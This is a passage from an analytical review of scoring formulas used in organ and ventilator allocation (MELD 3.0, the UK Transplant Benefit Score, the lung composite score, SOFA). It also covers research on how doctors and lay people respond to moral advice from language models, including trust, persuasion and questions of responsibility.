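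The writers also had instructions to cut background details that do not affect the choice. The model therefore does not have to decide which facts are relevant, so one that sensibly weighs the nurse's note about the drip in a one-page case may still miss it in a full record.

VALUEPRISM also gives the model only one turn, so nobody can correct it or add a fact halfway through. Chandak and colleagues say their design does not capture information gathering, consultation or negotiation, and Hosseini and colleagues call for tests in which a person can question the model's reasoning. A two-option case can test how a model weighs a treatment's benefits against its harms, but only after someone has written down both and what the patient thinks of them.

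## Scoring rules that already decide who is treated first

When there are more patients than available livers, lungs or ventilators, hospitals often use a formula to decide who goes first. These formulas have a narrower use than an ethics consultation. They rank people who have already agreed to treatment, so they could not be used to decide whether the 81-year-old should start dialysis. But some have ranked real patients for years, so researchers can study how those patients fared.

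### The American liver score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes organ allocation policy in the United States, ranks adults who need a liver largely by a score called MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease. OPTN adopted it in 2002. Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a greater risk of dying on the waiting list. The current version, MELD 3.0, replaced MELD-Na in July 2023. Its developers used the records of candidates registered between 2016 and 2018 to predict survival over 90 days:

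MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(B) + 0.82 (137 − Na) − 0.24 (137 − Na) ln(B) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(C) + 1.85 (3.5 − A) − 1.83 (3.5 − A) ln(C) + 6

B is bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, and C is creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. INR measures how slowly the blood clots, Na is sodium, A is albumin (a protein the liver makes) and ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation raises bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1 to 1, and caps creatinine at 3. It limits the sodium value to between 125 and 137 and the albumin value to between 1.5 and 3.5, then rounds the result to a whole number.

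Two of the terms each multiply one blood test result by another, like the product LW in the earlier dialysis example, so the weight of low sodium depends on bilirubin. A sodium level of 127 adds 8.2 points when bilirubin is 1 but only about 2.7 when it is 10. The developers could estimate these products because they had data from the whole national waiting list and a factual outcome to predict, whereas METHAD's developers had 69 cases and the opinions of ethicists.

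Suppose a man and a woman both have bilirubin 3.0, INR 1.5, creatinine 1.2, sodium 134 and albumin 3.0. Without the sex term, both would score 19.15. The term adds 1.33 for the woman, so after rounding she scores 20 and he scores 19.

This is not favouritism, because a woman's creatinine can be lower than a man's even when her kidneys work no better than his. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average. The last row of the table shows a woman whose kidneys work as well as the man's but whose creatinine is 1.0.

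| Patient | Creatinine | Score without the sex term | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.2 | 19.15 | 19 |
| Woman with the same blood results | 1.2 | 19.15 | 20 |
| Woman with the same kidney function | 1.0 | 17.29 | 19 |

MELD-Na had no sex term, so a woman like the one in the last row could wait behind men who were no sicker than she was. The 1.33 points correct for this only on average. If the man's creatinine were 1.5 and the woman's 1.2, the gap would be about 2.3 points, so she would still rank behind him.

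*Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women on the waiting list had 30% higher odds of death than men, and reports that MELD 3.0 corrected the risk classification of 15% of women and 4% of men. It is less clear whether this has helped women since 2023. According to MDedge, Kwong and colleagues compared the 12 months before and after the change to MELD 3.0, with more than 20,300 new candidates, and found that women's share of new registrations rose from 40.4% to 43.7%. The formula ranks people who are already on the list, so the increase may mean that doctors began to refer women they had previously thought unlikely to get a liver. But *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that MELD 3.0 has not improved survival for women on the list.

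Body size may be part of the reason. UPMC (2025), a hospital group, points out that women are often smaller, which the older scores did not fully take into account. A donor liver can still be too large for a small patient who receives the extra 1.33 points.

OPTN also had to decide whose score should include the extra points. In *Reply*, Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe a new data field, "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation", which is separate from birth sex to account for transgender candidates. Both answers may fail to correct creatinine properly for a patient whose hormone treatment has changed her muscle mass.

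### Exception points

Blood tests understate the danger for some patients. A liver tumour, for example, can grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile, even though the liver still works fairly well. Doctors can request exception points, which raise such a patient's score above the one the formula gives. The National Liver Review Board considers these requests. OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses and Update to Alcohol-Associated Diagnoses* explains that the board's members come from a nationwide pool of liver transplant physicians and surgeons.

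The American system formally takes context into account through exceptions. A doctor describes what is unusual about the patient, and other doctors judge whether it should count. Relying on their judgment brings back the variation between reviewers that a formula removes. Until 2019, regional boards reviewed the requests, and approval rates differed between regions. A national board now reviews them using written guidance, which OPTN (2025) proposed updating partly to make reviews more consistent.

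Some patients register at two transplant programmes, so their exception scores can be compared. In September 2025, a subcommittee discussed a complaint that such patients can receive a different score at each programme. OPTN (2025) records the argument that the score should depend on the patient's risk and not on the programme or the group of reviewers. A single complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and the two programmes may have described the patient differently. But value pluralism is a poor justification for giving the same patient two scores for the same illness, because the board is supposed to judge medical urgency.

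Many exception scores also vary by location, by design. *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, explains that these scores depend on the median MELD score at transplant for the donor's hospital. A patient with an exception can therefore have different scores for livers from different cities.

It is harder to tell whether different groups of patients receive exceptions equally. *Sex-based Disparities in Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* found differences between male and female candidates with liver cancer, but could not confirm that exception points were distributed equally between them. Even if men and women with liver cancer were treated equally, a generous exception for the disease would move more men than women up the list, because liver cancer is more common in men.

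An exception can also leave out relevant differences between patients. *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* used records of 30,565 candidates whose tumours were within the Milan criteria, which limit the size and number of tumours. American policy gives all such candidates the same priority, so those with more aggressive tumours more often become too ill for a transplant while they wait. The paper proposes another formula, which combines a MELD score with the extent of the tumours and the level of a protein in the blood. Formulas will probably replace many exceptions in this way. Once thousands of patients share a feature, researchers can estimate how much it should count, and the board only has to judge patients too unusual to appear in the data.

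### The British liver score

MELD puts the patient in most danger first. Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has instead offered many livers to the patient who would gain the most from them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the benefit of a transplant as a subtraction, which the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) applies over five years:

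TBS = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without it

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* lists 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor among the score's inputs. The score applies mainly to livers donated after brain death. Hospitals still choose who receives livers donated after the donor's heart has stopped.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes the earlier system, in which livers went to transplant centres by region and each centre chose a patient by estimated need. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the new scheme's first two years. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 11% of adults who joined the list in 2016–17 died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. That share fell to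 6% for those who joined in 2018–19, rose to 12% in the first pandemic year and was 8% for 2023–24. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

Younger patients seem to have done less well under the score. Researchers calculated it for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed. Patients aged 25 to 49 were as ill by the usual measures as those aged 60 or over, but the two groups' scores were very different.

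| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, both groups come fairly close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826 days, so nearly all the difference between their scores comes from how soon they would die without one. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without and 12 years with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 32.6 years and the older one 11.3. Counting only the first five years, the younger patient gains 2.6 years and the older one 4.3, so the older patient goes first.

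Offering the first liver to the older patient might save both patients if the older one has nine months left and the younger one can safely wait two years. But the case for this order depends on the prediction that older patients die much sooner than equally ill younger ones, and the researchers warn that biases in waiting-list data may make that prediction inaccurate. The patients who looked sickest often received transplants, so nobody saw how long they would have lived without one.

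Waiting also harms patients in ways the score leaves out. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to include quality of life and reconsider the five-year limit. One patient waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to do anything but sleep on the sofa. The limit was set because few longer-term data existed when the scheme began. A longer limit would help younger patients, but it would require predictions further into the future and would also be a decision to favour people with more life ahead of them.

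The scheme has a separate route for some illnesses that the score represents badly, such as those that cause unbearable itching. It allocates about 10% of eligible livers to this group by random draw. This is an honest approach, because nobody knows how to compare these patients' need with that of the others.

Patients with liver cancer had a different problem, which was that they were getting few named offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* records that this concerned the scheme's monitoring committee, and that its liver advisers agreed in November 2019 to review the matter. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), statisticians trying to update the model got unexpected results, which they traced to the choice of registration year for the baseline. New estimates took effect in October 2022, nearly three years after the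 advisers agreed to the review. In April 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

Every liver cancer patient on the list had to wait for the new estimates, but an accidental change can take effect immediately. In September 2019, an untested software change affected which patients appeared as candidates for named offers, and it took eight days to remove.

A formal review of the scheme has recommended replacing much of this design. PSC Support's *NLOS* response to the draft, dated September 2025, lists the main proposals. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable, and the score would represent need, including quality of life where possible. Patients and doctors would be able to calculate scores themselves, and there would be an appeals process for priority. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee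 had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written published criticism of how the score treats age and cancer.

### Choosing the weights in public

In the United States, the Composite Allocation Score gives each lung transplant candidate a single total by adding up points for medical urgency, expected survival after transplant and several other goals. Its designers had to state how much each goal should count. OPTN (2021) presented lungs as the first organ to move to this kind of score from rigid boundaries between groups of candidates.

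In August 2020, OPTN asked the transplant community to compare these goals two at a time and judge how much more important one was than the other. OPTN (2020) reports the results. The exercise used the analytic hierarchy process, a method that converts such judgments into weights. If a participant considers survival on the waiting list twice as important as survival after a transplant, and four times as important as placing lungs efficiently, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates the weights that fit them best.

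The lung committee repeated the exercise itself rather than simply adopting the community's answers. Members had discussed different views of the goals at a meeting two days earlier (OPTN, 2020). At the later meeting, staff explained that the survival model took age into account above 45, so putting more weight on survival after transplant would move older candidates down the list. The chair asked why the threshold was 45 when newer data suggested 55 (OPTN, 2020). This was partly a factual question, but the answer would affect how a 50-year-old fared under the committee's value judgement.

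Valapour reports that several rounds of this work led to weights of 15% for candidate biology and 20% for patient access, and that the committee wanted further analysis before deciding the other weights. In the version that took effect in March 2023, urgency, survival after transplant and patient access each had 25%, with most of the patient access weight going to children. Biology, which covers features such as blood group and height that make a suitable lung harder to find, had 15%, and efficient placement had 10%.

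Publishing the weights helps because anyone who thinks children get too many points can now cite the number and argue for a smaller one. But the weights depend on who took part and what they preferred that day, and the kidney experiments showed how much people's choices can waver. Publishing the weights also did not prevent mistakes. Within months, OPTN had to change the points for blood groups because candidates with group O were getting too few lungs. Patients may also struggle to follow the revisions. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to OPTN and HRSA asking them to clarify recent policy actions on the score.

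### When cost stood in for need

A designer can also make a value judgement without noticing it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The help was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. It did not use race as an input.

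Using cost to measure need underestimated how sick Black patients were, although cost seems a reasonable measure because sick people use more healthcare. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

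The algorithm was built to predict costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so testing it against cost data would not have revealed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' actual illnesses.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new training label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. In the manufacturer's national data, this reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Doctors could already override the original algorithm when deciding whom to enrol, but they corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than the new label did.

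### Kidney failure and ventilators

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states planned how to ration ventilators in case of a shortage. Most of the plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores failure in each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. A high total suggests that a patient is likely to die in hospital, so the plans gave patients with high totals lower priority.

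One of the six scores comes from creatinine, the same blood test that caused problems in MELD. A patient whose creatinine is above 5 gets all four points, whether the infection damaged her kidneys last week or they failed years ago. The 81-year-old could have lost her place in the queue for a ventilator because of kidney disease that dialysis might control. Kidney failure is also much more common among Black Americans, so the rule put them at a disadvantage even though it didn't use race.

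Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, tested SOFA on the records of 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulated triage, this error wrongly excluded 9.4% of all Black patients from the highest-priority group. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the difference between Black and white patients. The records predate the pandemic and nobody rationed these patients' care, so the study is evidence about what triage plans would have done. Hospitals rarely, if ever, had to apply those plans in full to ventilators.

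Some states changed their plans, including Utah, which revised its version in 2020 after a complaint to federal civil rights officials. The revised plan called for reasonable modifications to the SOFA calculation for patients with disabilities. Part of the score measures consciousness partly by speech, so without a modification, someone who could never speak might look much sicker than she was. But this is another exception, and a doctor would have had to think of it during an emergency, when people most want a simple rule.

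### Where the value judgement went

Unlike most of the earlier advisory systems, these rules produce some output that can be true or false. MELD predicts a patient's risk of dying within 90 days, and statisticians can check its predictions against the number of patients who died. But even perfect predictions would not show that the patient closest to death should be treated first. Somebody made that decision earlier, when choosing what the formula should predict. In the Scottish patients, the American and European scores did not favour older people as the British one did. A 35-year-old and a 65-year-old with equally severe disease could therefore change places in the queue if they moved to another country, even if every prediction were correct.

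Scoring rules make decisions much more consistent. Two hospitals that enter the same blood results get the same MELD score, whereas two doctors might judge the same patient differently. Language models choosing kidney recipients were also consistent, but no committee had decided which factors they should weigh. Decisions about exceptions and about whom to put on the list still vary, and this may be harder to notice because the final ranking looks precise.

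Making a score impartial can require data on traits that should not matter in themselves. Most people in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's survey thought that gender should not affect who gets a kidney. But a liver formula that ignored sex put women at a disadvantage, so its designers added sex to it. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise needed data on race to find the bias. The survey answer still makes sense if it means that being a woman should not count for or against anyone, but to achieve that, the liver formula's designers had to know how each measurement works in women.

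Openness made the most practical difference. Anyone can calculate a MELD score by hand and examine how its creatinine term affects women. The British charities complained that the weights in the Transplant Benefit Score were unclear, and asked for peer review and a public explanation. Obermeyer and colleagues could study a commercial product only because they had access to one hospital's scores and medical records. Patients also need a way to act on what they learn. American doctors can take an unusual case to a review board, but British patients who thought their score was wrong had no way to appeal their priority at the time of the review, which recommended creating one.

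### What doctors would have done instead

To tell whether a rule is better than doctors' own judgement, investigators need to know what the doctors would have decided without it. Published histories disagree about whether the disparity between the sexes existed before MELD. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities for accessing liver transplantation* states that MELD created differences that had not existed before. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, however, cites evidence that women's transplant rate was already 9% lower than men's before MELD and 14% lower under it. If the second account is right, MELD worsened an existing unfairness. Earlier allocation rules also influenced who got a liver, so the years before 2002 do not show what doctors would have decided on their own.

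The British before-and-after figures have similar limits. The share of adults who received a transplant within a year of joining the list rose from 71% for those registered in 2016–17 to 74% in the scheme's first year, then fell to 61% for 2023–24. Over the same period, the pandemic closed transplant units, donors became older and surgeons began to use machines that keep donated livers working outside the body. Comparing one year with another cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of these changes.

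British hospitals still allocate some livers themselves, but these decisions may not show how doctors would choose if there were no national score. PSC Support, which represents people with a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood, reports that some doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. Their choices are therefore partly a response to the score.

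A hospital could learn more by asking several doctors to rank the same waiting list before seeing the scores, and again a few weeks later. This would show how often they disagreed with the formula, with one another and with their own earlier rankings. It could not fully show whose ranking would have saved more lives, because each liver goes to one patient and nobody finds out how long the next person on the list would have lived with it.

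## How people receive machine advice on moral questions

An advisory system can affect a patient only through the people who read its advice, whereas a liver score ranks patients whether or not their doctors agree with it. Good advice doesn't help the patient if its readers ignore it, and readers who follow advice without thinking won't catch the system's mistakes.

### What German doctors expected

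For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 doctors in Germany who often treat patients without decisional capacity, 200 of them anaesthesiologists and 200 internists. The doctors belonged to an online panel, and recruitment continued until both groups were full, so there is no response rate. Doctors who join such a panel are probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues.

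The questionnaire asked respondents to imagine that their hospital's computer system could use clinical, demographic and personal details from the medical record to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Doctors or surrogates could consult the prediction when there was no valid advance directive and the patient's wishes were largely unknown. The survey was therefore about a preference predictor used as an aid, not a system like METHAD.

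The doctors were hesitant but did not reject the idea. They thought a predictor could ease the burden on surrogates, and had mixed views about its accuracy and its effect on patients' autonomy. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to retrace how the program reached its result. They viewed human ethics consultation more favorably. It was available at the hospitals of 81.8% of the doctors; 59.3% of those with access had used it, and 91.8% of those without access wanted it. The doctors were partly choosing a familiar service over a hypothetical tool, so their preference doesn't show what they would do with a working predictor.

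Nearly all of them (394) also wrote about the opportunities or risks in their own words. The table gives the most common answers.

| Hope | Doctors | Fear | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Dehumanised decisions | 146 |
| Objectivity and less bias | 88 | Overreliance on the program | 55 |
| Other benefits to the process | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

Some of these doctors used "objectivity" to mean impartiality. One hoped for an assessment independent of the doctor's own goals and philosophy of life, and another for independence from religious norms. The earlier findings about doctors' religion and their willingness to withdraw life support suggest that such influence is a real problem. But a predictor that removes the doctor's values may replace them with the average wishes of similar patients, and other doctors in the survey objected that a decision based on demographic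 data is not an individual one.

One doctor wrote that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate but that the program would not consider them. Benzinger and colleagues take this as a sign that an objective program could override a patient's right to be irrational. This reading seems to confuse two kinds of program. One that calculates the best treatment might ignore an irrational refusal, but one trained to predict what patients want would learn irrational wishes too, if they were common enough.

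Another doctor valued ethics consultation because it makes the team and relatives pause and ask whether the treatment is good and whether the patient wants it. A program that gives an answer in seconds would satisfy doctors who hoped for speed, but it could also remove the opportunity for that discussion.

Patients may be more welcoming, up to a point. In a 2016 survey by David Wendler and colleagues, which the German paper cites, patients supported a preference predictor if it made predictions more accurate and eased the burden on their relatives. But they preferred to rely on the relative when the predictor gave a different answer. A predictor could change the decision only in those cases, so these patients were accepting a tool that would mostly confirm what their families already thought.

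### What academics had left out

The 2023 review of reasons by Benzinger and colleagues shows what academics were discussing before the survey. Of the 44 publications it covered, 20 were commentaries and only one reported empirical research. The review's counts therefore show how often academics raised a reason, not how often the problem or benefit occurs in hospitals.

Some authors expected algorithms to make more objective decisions, for example by assessing candidates for major surgery without the usual racial and social biases. Others doubted that anyone could reduce ethical deliberation to equations, or thought that "context and explanations are still hard for algorithms to grasp". The doubt about context now needs to be more specific, because language models have since changed their recommendations when researchers altered morally relevant facts. However, the tests gave them those facts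 in a short, tidy case.

The review also found that authors wrote far less about justice than about autonomy. Most did not mention whether users could understand how a program reached its advice, though most of the German doctors cared strongly about this. Authors wrote almost nothing about how people and machines would work together. Experiments with language models have since provided some evidence on this, though mostly outside hospitals.

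### When people prefer the machine's answer

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short moral explanations. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one explanation, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers used the best student answers from a class of 68.

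Participants were not told that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', but not as more compassionate. The typical participant rated GPT-4's answer as more intelligent in three more pairs than they did the student's. After learning that a chatbot had written half of the answers, 80% of participants correctly identified the chatbot's answer in more than half of the pairs.

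Doing better than first-year students is a low standard for an ethics adviser. Later experiments compared machine advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes an experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes a researcher named Maier, who says the difference was slight. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the columns.

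Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by choosing 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students, and people recruited online. Without knowing who had written what, the raters found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When forced to choose, they picked GPT-4's reply 57% of the time.

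The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this kind of choice. The uncertainty range is roughly one third to three quarters, so the experts could have clearly preferred either source.

High ratings show that people like the advice, which matters if the aim is to get them to use it, but they are much weaker evidence that the advice is right. As the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American, a rater who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about long and seriously.

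Raters can also mistake good writing for good judgement. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a 2025 reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this objection in its title. GPT-4's answers were on average about a quarter longer than the students', and 70% of participants said that length or word choice distinguished the two. Meincke and colleagues' imitation of Appiah reduces this problem in their own comparison, but two replies that matched perfectly in style could still share a mistake. Maier found, for instance, that language models favour inaction even more than people do. Readers who partly share this preference may not notice it in well-written advice against starting dialysis.

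Raters also cannot easily notice what an adviser failed to ask. Two well-written replies about the 81-year-old might both assume that she meant dialysis when she spoke of machines, and a rater comparing them would have no reason to mark either down. A better experiment would deliberately include such faults and test whether ratings fell. If people rated fluent advice that ignored her remark about machines as highly as advice that asked about it, their ratings would be useless for this purpose.

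### How much the label matters

In a second experiment with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues tested whether people object to advice because it comes from a machine. One group read only the dilemmas and chose a human expert over ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. Another group read both replies with their sources named and preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. When the sources were hidden, participants preferred the human's reply 46.3% of the time.

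The large drop after people had read the advice may partly reflect a change in the question. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which reply was more useful. Someone whose mother is dying might prefer to talk to a person and still find the chatbot's answer more helpful. The seven-point difference between the last two groups is a cleaner measure of the label's effect, and it is fairly small.

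*A moral Turing test* found that participants agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whether or not one had. A hospital could therefore make machine advice more acceptable by hiding its source, but this would deprive the family of a fact they may consider important.

### Whether advice changes the user's own judgement

People can also dislike taking moral advice from a machine and still be influenced by it. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In one version,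 the participant could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it was to push a large stranger off a bridge.

Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the argument to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The judgements they said they would have made still depended on which argument they had read, which should not have happened if they were right.

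The analysis included only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who correctly remembered who had advised them and what the advice was. People who paid less attention were probably less influenced, so the effect on casual readers may be smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it measured the difference between opposite recommendations, not how far each one moved people from their original view.

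In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers found that the advice influenced people's judgements even when ChatGPT gave no argument for it. An explanation may therefore protect people less than the German doctors hoped.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found limits to ChatGPT's influence in two studies with 1,925 participants in total. Its advice had about as much effect as an expert's but did not change every decision. Decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, while trust in AI made no such difference. The effect of this fear is relevant to hospitals because doctors usually request ethics advice when they are unsure.

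In more recent work, people stated their own judgement first. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that, after reading a language model's counterargument, 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch version of the trolley problem and 37% in the version with the stranger. Some might have changed their minds anyway, as people in the kidney experiments sometimes did without reading an argument.

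Talking with a model that has a settled moral outlook can shift a person's general moral inclinations, not only their answer to one question. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested two models, one programmed to reason deontologically, that is, from duties and prohibitions, and the other to reason as a utilitarian. Participants' moral inclinations were measured after a conversation. People who had talked to the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than a control group. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in that group scored higher than about 78% of the control group. The utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 standard deviations but did not significantly reduce deontological inclination.

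These are large effects for a conversation, although a shift in someone's score does not show that they would decide differently about a patient. If doctors responded in the same way, a model that gave little weight to autonomy would recommend overriding patients' wishes more often and also make doctors less likely to object. Checking how often doctors overruled the model would then give false reassurance, because growing agreement might mean only that they had adopted its priorities.

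A doctor at work has a real patient, colleagues who may disagree, and legal duties, all of which could make her harder to sway than someone reading about a trolley problem. But she may also be tired and in a hurry. Doctors did little to correct the biased cost algorithm, which suggests that professional training is not a reliable defence against bad machine advice.

### Giving the family a reason

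Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, argue that staff who follow machine advice cannot properly justify their decisions to patients, relatives or colleagues. They describe a real case in which a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, began refusing his antiretroviral drugs in hospital. His refusal distressed the nurses, but so did the thought of forcing the drugs on him.

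A clinical ethicist agreed with the nurses that it can be right to force a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient. But this patient would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, and the drugs could not help him in the long run without his cooperation. The nurses now understood why his case differed from the ones they had in mind and could explain this to his family.

Suppose a program had recommended accepting the refusal. METHAD could show that autonomy had counted for more than the medical benefit, and MedEthEx could print its rule. According to Byrnes and Robinson, neither would explain why autonomy should count for more in this case. It would be like saying that a football team won because it scored more points. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* adds that MedEthEx cannot learn from two ethicists who disagree, so it approximates the advice of the one who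 trained it. A nurse who cited the program would in effect be citing an ethicist the family had never met, and could not give that person's reasons.

If a language model were used to explain another program's verdict, it would be making up a rationale after the fact. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. Some doctors might recommend the operation for those reasons, but he did not.

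Human ethicists may, more often than they realise, justify their advice with reasons that did not produce it. Krügel and colleagues note that people's moral judgements often rest on intuition rather than reasoning. Ethics specialists' advice about the patient in a vegetative state was related to what they would want for themselves, yet few of them would give a family that reason. If advice is acceptable only when the stated reasons produced it, much human advice is unacceptable too.

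The family may want to know why the adviser said this or, separately, why it is the right thing to do. The point about twice-daily drugs answers the second question equally well even if the ethicist started with a hunch and found the argument later. If a language model produced the same point, the nurses could check it against the drug schedule, accept it and explain it in their own words, and their justification would no longer depend on the model.

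Byrnes and Robinson are still right that it matters whether an adviser's reasons are connected to the advice. ChatGPT could argue fluently for and against the same sacrifice, so a plausible argument from it was little evidence of which answer was better. One can test for the connection by changing the fact the argument relies on. For example, if a single injection could replace the daily pills, an adviser who had relied on the pill schedule should reconsider. An ethicist or model that would not reconsider has given a rationalisation.

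### Deference

Byrnes and Robinson's other objection is a dilemma about authority. If staff may disregard the program's advice, they will follow it only when it matches their own view, which makes the program pointless. If they must follow the advice, nobody can stop the program's mistakes, including those caused by a typing error. A hospital that employed an ethicist to check the advice would hardly need the program.

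Staff can ignore human ethicists too. Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist gives reasons that a doctor feels some pressure to answer, and can respond to the answer. The conversation also lets the doctor explain details that do not fit on a form. This explains well the advantage of an ethicist over METHAD, but it is less decisive against a language model that can give reasons and respond to objections, although such a model may give in too easily or miss something an ethicist would notice in person.

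Optional advice can still be useful, because a doctor can treat unexpected advice as a reason to look again, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggested for the surgeon at 3 a.m. About a third of the people in the counterargument experiment reversed their own judgement, which casts doubt on the prediction that staff would follow only advice they already agreed with. The greater danger is that staff will defer to optional advice more than anyone intended.

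Irrelevant features can add to the authority of a machine's advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations when it seems intelligent, and that its voice can contribute to this impression. A hospital could reduce the effect by having doctors write down their own view before they see the advice. They could still change their minds, but the record would show how often they did and in which direction.

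### Loss of skill

Some authors in the 2023 review fear that doctors will stop developing the ethical sensitivity that comes from dealing with difficult cases. Their fear is plausible because many doctors get little practice discussing such cases formally. If a program settles the few that arise, a junior doctor may never learn to ask what a patient meant by an old remark.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's distinction between being able to act as if one were more intelligent and actually becoming so. A doctor who repeats a program's good advice acts as if she were more intelligent without becoming so. She may serve her patients better while the program works, but she may be unprepared when it fails or when it can't handle a patient's situation.

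A program could also improve a student's moral judgment, since having to defend each answer might give her more practice than she would otherwise get. Researchers could test the effect by training two groups of junior doctors, one with an advice program and one without, then giving both groups new cases with no help. They should score the doctors' questions as well as their recommendations, because a doctor could remember a program's usual verdicts without having learned which facts matter.

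### Who answers for the decision

If the 81-year-old starts dialysis on a program's advice and spends her last months frightened and in pain, her family may want to know who is responsible. The candidates include the doctor, the developers and the hospital managers who bought the program. Byrnes and Robinson argue that the answer depends partly on how much freedom staff have to reject the advice, and that staff with less freedom deserve less blame for following it. A hospital that makes a program's advice binding should therefore accept more of the responsibility.

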